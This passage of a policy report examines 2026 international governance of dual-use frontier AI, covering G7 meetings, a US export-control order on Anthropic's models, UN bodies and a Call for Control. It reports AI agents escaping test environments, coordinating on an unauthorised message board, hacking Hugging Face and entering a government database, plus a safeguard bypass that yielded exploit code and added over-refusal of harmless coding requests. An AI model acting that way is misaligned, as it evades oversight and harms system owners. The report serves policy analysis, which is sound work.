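A report can also reach the wrong office within a government. Boulanin and colleagues observe that economy or industry ministries usually lead on responsible AI, while cybersecurity agencies, interior ministries and foreign ministries each handle particular kinds of misuse. They find the same division among UN bodies, none of which can consider the whole problem. If a foreign company's agent broke into a health insurer, the incident would concern at least a health ministry, a cybersecurity agency and a foreign ministry, so even a prompt warning might go to an office with no power to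 act on it.

The Medicare breach also raises the question of who is liable, which Boulanin and colleagues don't discuss and the G7 code does not settle. Computer-crime laws generally punish people who mean to break in, so they are hard to apply when an agent breaks in without being asked to. A victim could sue for negligence instead, but a court might have to decide which country's law applies, and most of the evidence about the agent would be on the developer's servers abroad. Open weights make this harder still. If, for example, one company publishes a model in China, another adapts it in Germany and a customer in Brazil runs the agent that causes the damage, each could plausibly blame the other two.

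### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some dual-use knowledge comes from research, without any attack or accident. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which rest on different mathematics.

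The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The statement mentions no other government, although the vulnerable mathematics may protect banks, hospitals and ministries almost anywhere.

Outsiders had already received a confusing warning on 2 December. Three American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate notice that day from the NSA alone described the discoveries as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Neither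 Anthropic nor OpenAI has named an affected algorithm.

There are good reasons for secrecy. When researchers find a flaw in software, they usually tell its maker first and publish after it is repaired. Widely used mathematics has no single maker to tell, and organisations can take years to replace it. Naming the algorithm now would show attackers where to look long before most users had moved to something safer. The public also received the advice it most needed, to change to the newer standards quickly. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to* (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no sudden collapse of encryption was coming.

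Secrecy also has disadvantages, mostly for people outside the arrangement. The two companies plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended, and to finish sooner with the most critical ones, which they can identify. A hospital in Kenya or a tax office in Portugal has to plan the same expensive change without knowing which of its systems are exposed. Foreign governments may also hesitate to rely on the NSA's judgement, because the agency gathers foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and could exploit a weakness that others have not yet fixed.

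The Rupture Brief describes the gap most directly, calling knowledge of where encryption fails "the private holding" of two companies and the officials they consult. This is slightly overstated, since the companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs" and that others could make similar discoveries. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. But the possibility of independent discovery is also a reason to tell more governments, because it means secrecy protects users for only a limited time, and countries that know nothing specific will make the least use of that time.

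No international body exists to receive such findings from companies, decide which governments need them and agree on a publication date. The Hiroshima code encourages developers to share information with public authorities "as appropriate". The two companies can claim to have done so by telling the US government. A Chinese developer that found a similar weakness and told only the Chinese government could also claim to have followed the code.

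## The Évian summit and access to restricted models, 2026

Some months before the cryptography disclosure, the G7 digital and technology ministers (2026) returned to the dual-use risks they had left out in Montréal. In a declaration agreed in Paris on 29 May 2026, they recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They did not mention nuclear weapons, which the Hiroshima code includes, and gave no reason.

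The ministers also promised to start discussions during France's presidency on making AI risk assessments easier to understand and compare. The OECD and members of the International Network of testing institutes would take part. This could help officials, who have no agreed way to tell, for example, whether OpenAI's "High" level describes the same danger as another company's. But the ministers set no deadline for a result, and they also expected the discussions to promote innovation and adoption.

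They were slightly more cautious about open models than they had been in Montréal. They still stressed the benefits, but they wanted clearer terms for different degrees of openness and mentioned "the management of possible risks".

The declaration did not cover who should be able to use a model too dangerous for general release. This had been a practical question since April, when Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a group of companies and institutions because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Two weeks after the Paris meeting, the US government turned the question of access into a diplomatic problem.

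### The export control order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked for risky requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and passed them to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme in early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

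Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, they essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It identified several and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The request is an example of dual use, since a programmer repairing a hospital's software and an attacker trying to break into it would both start by looking for flaws.

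On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the directive the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

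The directive was a considerable change in how the government used export controls. The department had earlier advised that using hosted software is not an export, but the directive applied even to people who only typed questions into Fable 5. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which made it hard for other developers to know what might trigger a similar order.

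Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But if the result is right, the order denied British and Japanese users an ability they could get from a Chinese model.

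Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Some observers suspected other motives for the order. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a Pentagon contract. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery", according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). He found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while keeping the best models from Britain. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its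 model was.

The administration presented the order as temporary. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible.

### Allies without a way to appeal

The order made no exception for allies. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 countries were "quite annoyed and upset" about the different treatment of non-American users.

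Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Three days after the launch, the directive, as Anthropic described it, barred all British nationals, apparently including those testers. Anthropic could send senior executives to negotiate with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, but allied governments and foreign customers, such as a Canadian power company, had no agreed procedure for requesting an exemption, examining the evidence or asking for the decision to be reconsidered.

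Neither the export-control groups nor the International Network could fill this gap, because they cannot make a member grant access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the order and the June executive order are quietly moving decisions about access to frontier models from open politics to national security.

Restricting access can weaken security. At the time of the summit, no European bank had access to Mythos, although experts feared that it could make attacks on banks much more powerful (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). A bank that cannot use the best tool for finding its own flaws has to rely on weaker tools, and attackers may eventually get something just as good as the best one.

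There is also a case for the American government's caution. Each new user of a model with few safeguards could misuse it or give someone else access. A government that thinks a safeguard has failed may need to act within hours, before it can consult six allies. But these concerns support a short emergency suspension better than a rule based on nationality, because an American criminal could use the same bypass as a foreign one.

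### Positions at the summit

G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June. On the last day they had a working lunch with more than a dozen AI executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, Kirton (2026) counts this as only the second formal session with business representatives at a G7 summit, after one with internet executives in 2011.

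The United States neither promised its allies access nor ruled it out. According to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a White House official spoke of "an open line of communication with our allies" and a continuing commitment to resolve the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

President Macron thought it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that he wanted governments' security agencies to cooperate directly, and promised more funding for French AI in case international cooperation failed. Macron also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress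 on broadening access* (2026).

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. Stargardter reports that she praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. She argued that letting the EU use the best models would benefit both sides because their financial systems are interconnected. For example, a flaw in a German bank's payment software could quickly become a problem for American banks.

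Canada wanted access but was preparing to manage without it. On the way to the summit, Prime Minister Mark Carney said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", and that the Anthropic case showed the need to "build out and diversify". Canada had already announced a plan to help middle powers and like-minded countries develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

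The company heads agreed that governments should set rules but disagreed on who should lead. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, told the Associated Press that "the consensus was we need something". Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", and called for an international forum on testing standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a coalition led by the United States, which Canada supported.

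These executives also had commercial interests. Anthropic had lost its newest products five days earlier, and Cohere was trying to sell to governments and companies that wanted control over their own AI. Altman's plea for governments to make the rules is still hard to dismiss as simple self-interest, because those rules would also constrain OpenAI.

### What the leaders put in writing

Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, counted nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously, none of them devoted to frontier AI. The leaders dealt with the subject in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders’ statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), a text mainly about the world economy. They made three requests:

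- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies, and consider its effects on productivity and jobs.
- The G7 Cyber Expert Group should, "as appropriate", share more information and identify best practices in response to recent developments in frontier models.
- Cybersecurity agencies should have more dialogue with the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

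The request to the Cyber Expert Group makes sense for financial risks, because its members work for financial authorities and could quickly pass on a warning about a flaw in payment software. They are less well placed to help a hospital or a water company.

The leaders did not mention the Commerce Department's order or access to restricted models. They also did not discuss biological weapons, testing before release or incident reporting, and they set no deadline for the work they requested. The digital ministers had named chemical and biological misuse less than three weeks before. The leaders called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy and other commodities.

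Macron announced a more ambitious plan at the closing press conference. Several democracies would create a platform to set common standards for frontier models and share security information, and ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. He said the leaders had agreed to this, but the plan does not appear in the growth statement, so the announcement is best treated as the chair's account of the discussion.

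### The trusted partners proposal

Allied delegates raised the possibility of an exemption with Lutnick at the opening dinner on 15 June. The proposed scheme would give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to restricted American models such as Mythos 5, mainly to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes the idea as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure.

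Diplomats told Rose and colleagues that the partners could be countries or companies. If Germany were a partner, its government could presumably decide which banks and utilities needed the model, and would have to answer for any leak. If Washington instead approved companies one by one, it could choose among German firms itself, and a small water utility might never get access.

The negotiators published no conditions for access, so it was unclear what security measures a partner would need, whether it could share its access with contractors, or whether Washington would have to give notice before withdrawing it. Without protection against sudden withdrawal, a partner's access would still depend on one government's decision.

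The phrase "trusted partners" also appears in two American documents from the same month, with different meanings.

| Source | Who the partners are | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Organisations that developers help the government to choose | Early access to a covered model, after the government |
| Évian talks, 15 to 17 June | Allied countries or companies | Restricted American models, on unpublished conditions |
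| Commerce Department letter, 26 June | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in the US | Mythos 5 |

The letter of 26 June partly restored access to Mythos 5 but did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. On the same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners.

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export them or to let foreign nationals in the United States use them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

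Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but Fable 5 would now refuse harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, computing power for tests, and prompt warnings about serious bypasses. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted Lutnick as saying the two sides had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" is odd because the government's executive order, four weeks earlier, had expressly created no licensing requirement.

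Allied users therefore regained Fable 5 through a settlement between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic made its new promises only to the United States, and it was still working with Washington to restore Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing's foreign members.

Macron had predicted progress on wider access within weeks, and he was partly right, as Fable 5 returned. But there is little sign that the trusted partners scheme went further. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded on 2 July that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases". The EU had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, even though Washington was still restricting the EU's access to frontier models.

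In August the administration was keeping its rules for frontier models private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). By early December no G7 government appeared to have announced a list of partners, conditions for access or an appeals procedure. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, refers to advanced AI that is "widely available to all", but only as a general aim. The return of Fable 5 may have removed much of the pressure to agree on anything more specific.

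### When is a bypass serious enough?

Anthropic drew a more technical lesson from the dispute. Governments and developers have no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is, so they can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether to withdraw a model. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, the company began drafting a scale based on four questions:

- How much more can a user do with the bypass than with tools that are already widely available?
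- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone discover or obtain it?

Going by Anthropic's evidence, the bypass that led to the order would score very low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on the last, since the prompt seems to have been fairly simple. A government could reasonably tolerate an easy bypass that gives attackers nothing new, but it would want to act quickly if a bypass gave many people a new way to attack power grids.

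A shared scale would give allies something specific to ask Washington about, though it would not settle who has the authority to withdraw a model. Digital ministers promised in May to hold discussions on comparing risk assessments, and those would be a suitable place to examine the scale. Governments should probably not leave the drafting to developers, who lose money whenever a bypass scores high enough to take a model offline.

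### Did Évian achieve anything substantial?

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, judges the summit favourably. Digital commitments were a smaller share of the total than at Kananaskis in 2025 (47 per cent), but Bitter thinks their substance more than compensated. Bitter's evidence includes the executives' attendance, the reported trusted partners programme and the new work for the Cyber Expert Group. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, stresses that no binding commitments emerged.

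Constantin is right, but every G7 summit would fail by that measure. A fairer test is whether the members later did anything they would not otherwise have done. Kirton reports that members' compliance with their many digital commitments from Kananaskis averaged 91 per cent, with the United States at 84 per cent, which gives some grounds for optimism. But promises to talk are easy to keep, and finance ministers could fulfil much of the Évian request by holding a meeting.

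Bitter's case is weakest on access to models. The trusted partners programme was still only a reported idea. Bitter also cites a unanimous agreement on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI, but that wording is not in the growth statement. It may come from the leaders' separate call on protecting children online, in which case the agreement would be much less relevant to cyberattacks or weapons.

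The summit may have helped restore access to the models, but nobody outside the negotiations between Anthropic and the Commerce Department can say how much. Allies complained to Lutnick in person, and the department lifted the controls two weeks later. Anthropic and the department both attributed the outcome to their own negotiations and the company's work on the security problem.

Évian mattered more as a diplomatic event than as a source of rules. The other members got the United States to discuss access to its most advanced models, a subject the G7's earlier AI texts had not covered. If Washington issued a similar order, those members would know whom to contact, but they would have no more right to an exemption or an explanation than they had in June.

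Bitter also points out that the emerging framework excludes China. The G7 can talk to China when it wants to, as it had on 11 June, when its members held a videoconference with China and partner countries about global economic imbalances. Macron said it was the first of its kind in more than 20 years. Excluding China makes sense for the trusted partners scheme, which was partly meant to strengthen defences against China. But it seriously weakens common standards on testing and misuse, because Chinese developers publish capable models that people in every G7 country can download.

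## The United Nations and the call for control, 2024 to 2026

Unlike the G7, the United Nations includes China, along with nearly every country that a misused model might harm. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote. The United States had sponsored the resolution, but by September 2026 an American official was warning the Security Council against global governance of AI. In the meantime the UN had set up a scientific panel and a regular forum on AI, neither of which can impose rules.

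### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, on 22 September 2024. They promised to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and help poorer countries build AI expertise. They also called on standards bodies to make their AI standards compatible. The Compact does not require developers to test their models or report incidents.

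Diplomats then took eleven months to agree on how the two bodies would work. Under the terms the Assembly adopted in August 2025, the panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The experts review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and summarise it in an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel can't require a company to hand over a model or its records.

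The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarise the discussion, so the result has roughly the standing of a chair's statement.

The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military AI, much as governments had kept military matters out of the talks on the Compact. This limit is awkward for dual-use models, because the panel can assess whether a model can find flaws in a hospital's software but not how an army uses the same ability. The Assembly deals with autonomous weapons and other military AI in separate resolutions.

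The United States accepted the panel's terms of reference in 2025, but six months later, in February 2026, it voted against appointing the panel's 40 members. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Most American allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

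Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also chairs the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The two projects overlap a good deal, since both review existing research. The UN panel's advantage is political, because governments that were never invited to Bletchley had a vote on who would sit on it.

The panel issued a brief on AI agents as the General Assembly's annual session opened in September 2026. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the brief describes how a group of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face in July. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's own reconstruction counts about 17,600 actions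 over five days. The panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

The panel published this about two months after the incident, which is quick for a UN body. It gave governments without a testing institute an account that did not come directly from OpenAI or the American government. But the panel has no investigators, so it can only write about break-ins that companies or outside researchers have disclosed.

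### The three demands

On 21 September, the day the panel issued its warning, a group of leaders organised by Finland and Norway published a joint statement on frontier models (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They pointed to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real systems without permission. The text is a political statement by individual leaders, not a UN resolution, and creates no legal duties.

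The leaders' one demand of companies was to develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. A company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors, so this would require legislation. The EU already has such a law, and Germany and the other EU signatories apply it. Testing is voluntary in Canada, Australia and Singapore, so the demand implies new laws there, though the leaders did not promise any.

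Testing before release would not have prevented the incident that had alarmed many of the leaders, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A law based on the leaders' demand would therefore also need rules on how securely companies run their tests, which they did not ask for.

The leaders also said that governments and regional organisations should develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Australia had a direct interest in incident reporting. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the Call and two days later disclosed in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, apparently in the June breach that his government learned about only in September. Shared reporting could have shortened the delay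 if it had required someone to pass on the news. The leaders did not define a serious incident, set a deadline for reports or say which office should receive them. The Hiroshima code had also left these points open in 2023.

The demand with the widest reach is that UN members build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international body that could set standards, "enable verification" and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The wording is cautious. It does not commit anyone to founding the body, and it leaves open whether the body would verify compliance with its own inspectors or rely on national institutes. Several organisations have since proposed designs for such a body.

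The role in convening states does not appear in the G7's texts, and the British tests of November 2026 show how it might work. Suppose governments had set the threshold at taking over a well-secured company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra would have crossed it in the British institute's tests, shortly before OpenAI launched the model. The institute would have had to tell the new body, which would then have called a meeting. But the institute published its results only after the launch. Unless the rules made the developer wait, the states would probably have met to discuss a model that customers were already using. The leaders did not ask for such a delay, or say what states could decide at the meeting.

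The Call omits much of the dual-use problem. Its description of recent events covers cyberattacks and agents that exceed their instructions, but not biological or chemical weapons. It also does not specifically address open-weight models.

### Who signed

The first list had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Some published counts are higher. Aguirre wrote of 22 countries, perhaps counting names, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* on 22 September. The list remained open to other leaders, so these figures describe only its first two days.

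Two G7 countries were on the list of 21 September. Mark Carney signed for Canada and Friedrich Merz for Germany. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. France, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States were not on the list, and a day later Stanciuc still named all of them except Italy among the absentees. China and India had not signed either.

The signatories were more varied than the G7 and included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Half of the ten members of the International Network of testing institutes were represented: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. Britain was not represented, although its institute has done some of the most advanced public testing.

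Some governments that did not sign the Call still supported international talks on AI. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency in 2027, and France convened the Security Council to discuss frontier AI two days after the Call appeared. The American absence more clearly reflected opposition. In the General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

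Without the United States and China, the signatories had jurisdiction over few of the leading developers. Their main leverage was control over access to their markets, especially the EU's.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France used its rotating presidency of the Council in September to call a ministerial briefing on AI and international security. The Council had discussed AI before, including in an open debate a year earlier where speakers called it a "double-edged sword", according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity*. The September briefing was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

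France justified holding such a meeting in the Security Council, which is responsible for peace and security, by arguing that AI makes dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to obtain. If the Council accepted that frontier AI threatened peace, it could in principle legally require every country to make developers test for biological misuse, much as Resolution 1540 requires countries to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. No other international body could impose such a requirement as quickly.

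French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared AI to atomic energy and said countries must regulate it to benefit from it and avoid the worst. He urged them to write common rules within the UN, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted a single set of global standards and promised to put the control of AI at the centre of the G20's work in 2027. He said of the company heads' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right."

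Those warnings came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He argued that rival countries had cooperated over powerful new technologies before and should do so again. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for handling misuse and loss of control.

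An agreement on biological weapons might be the easiest of these to reach, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans states from developing them by any method. Extending that ban to AI developers is difficult because governments still have not settled how much help a model may give.

Bengio said the companies admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions". He told ambassadors that the agents' behaviour that summer included "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He also rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying that their own choices had created the race. His response is only partly convincing, because a company that slowed down alone could not be sure that the others would follow.

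Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI. The panel he co-chairs is not allowed to prescribe policy, so this is best read as his own view.

No resolution or agreed statement appears in reports of the meeting. Briefings do not normally lead to either, and the permanent members' positions would have made both unlikely.

### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow said

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". The Center on International Cooperation quotes the United States as accepting international dialogue on AI but warning that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios had rejected global governance in similar terms in New Delhi in February.

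He also told the Council that the United States wanted its allies and partners "to share in the benefits of this technology". Three months earlier, his government had barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The two positions are consistent if Washington wants to share American AI on terms it sets and can change. Other governments therefore have little reason to think they would be free to decide for themselves without common rules.

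China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal weight to be given to development and security. He wanted every country to be free to choose its AI technology, and warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that forced others to take sides. He accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and asked countries to promote open-source models instead. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises his position as a call for shared global governance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

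Other governments cannot tell from China's general support for oversight which controls it would accept. Its support for open models conflicts with the Call's idea of meeting when a model crosses a threshold, because the weights might already be public by then. China could resolve this conflict by accepting tests before publication, but nothing reported from Fu's speech suggests that it has offered to.

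Russia's deputy representative agreed that people must keep control over AI, but said each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted international talks between governments, with decisions made by consensus, Xinhua reports. In the talks on autonomous weapons, the consensus rule has let Russia block or weaken the result.

The United States and Russia both objected to international controls on AI, and either could veto a Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540. The Council's power to bind states is therefore of little use for AI while either country objects. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, as its vote on the panel showed, but the Assembly can only make recommendations.

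### Universal membership and speed

The UN's record partly supports the criticism that it is too slow. Seventeen months passed between the Compact and the appointment of the panel's members, and another seven before the brief on agents. In April 2026, between the appointments and the brief, a model took over one of the British institute's simulated networks for the first time. An institution that took two years to begin work would be poorly suited to setting a threshold for the next model.

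Most of that time went into creating the panel, though. Once it existed, it responded to the July incident in about two months. A standing body could respond to incidents faster than diplomats could negotiate a new one each time, provided that governments had already agreed on what it was allowed to do. The leaders who signed the Call seem to have drawn a similar lesson, since they asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms.

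Smaller groups have produced texts faster but have not been noticeably better at creating obligations. The signatories of the Call published demands for testing and verification within about two months of the Hugging Face incident, but they did not include the countries where most frontier models are made. The G7 includes the United States, but its leaders' text at Évian was vaguer than the Call. The Center on International Cooperation also describes a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" that September. Such a deal can cover most of the leading developers, but it need not help a third country. If an American AI agent broke into a database in Kenya, a deal between the United States and China would not necessarily ensure that the Kenyan government was told.

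The best practical argument for universal membership is that almost any country can be harmed by dual-use AI, even though very few can build a frontier model. In the General Assembly's main debate that September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. A UN reporting channel could serve all those governments without agreement on how to license models, and it would require much less of the United States than a global regulator would. The few governments with authority over the developer would still make emergency decisions, such as whether to suspend a model after a serious bypass of its safeguards.

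### No limit on AI that builds AI

Critics at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, thought the Call did not go far enough. Mark Brakel, its policy director, described the proposals for an international institution and for inspectors as "excellent first steps". But Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, wanted governments to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to develop more capable AI that then helps to develop its own successor. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had urged countries to demand such limits until researchers found a way to make the process safe. Aguirre, who heads the institute, had already called for a complete halt to recursive self-improvement, licences before development and release, and criminal liability for executives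 whose systems cause serious harm.

The criticism identifies a real weakness. A test before release does not necessarily cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. The company could use that model to build a stronger one, and the stronger one to build another, without releasing any of them. Its models might pass several thresholds unnoticed before it had to submit one for testing. Meetings of states also depend on having some time between one dangerous capability and the next, and faster development would reduce that time.

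A limit would be difficult to write, however. Developers already use models to write code, check results and run experiments, and it is hard to say when this ordinary assistance becomes self-improvement. A ban on all of it would affect much useful work, including safety research. A limit on only the most autonomous work would depend on companies' internal records. The Call's signatories would also have had little direct authority to enforce either rule, because most of the relevant developers are American or Chinese.

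To address enforcement, Brakel proposes investing in hardware verification, technology in or around AI chips that would let one country check how another uses them. He hopes this could support a future agreement between the United States and China. It would not help enforce the immediate limits he wants, which would have to rely on pressure and whatever access companies allowed. According to Brakel, Amodei and Altman had proposed on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems. Inspectors with access to internal models could notice, well before any release, that a company was handing its research over to AI. Brakel added the condition that governments should not shield the companies from liability in return.

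## G7 ministers and the Paris Declaration, October to December 2026

G7 digital and technology ministers discussed AI security again at an online meeting on 20 October 2026, about four weeks after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council. The meeting produced a chair's statement, which carries less weight than the declaration the same ministers agreed in May. On 9 November President Macron brought together a different group in Paris, where nine governments and nine companies signed the more detailed Paris Declaration. The United States took part in both meetings but did not sign the Paris Declaration.

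### The chair's statement of 20 October

France's minister for AI and digital affairs chaired the October meeting, and all seven members, the EU and the OECD attended. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for a separate discussion on protecting young people online. Japan's communications ministry issued a provisional translation of the chair's statement, which 春夏冬 describes in detail.

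The statement divides the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first is risks from the models themselves, namely cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to people losing control. The second is misuse by malicious actors, for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. As in May, the ministers did not mention nuclear weapons.

The ministers discussed measures that developers could take to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage of development, including before and during release. Communist members of Japan's parliament had urged their government to propose halting frontier models, but the ministers discussed how to manage them instead.

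According to the statement, the discussion showed that several approaches in G7 countries were converging. This is partly true, since the EU and California both expect large developers to assess severe risks. But the EU can fine a developer that refuses, while the American federal framework is voluntary. A list of measures that developers could take does not remove that difference.

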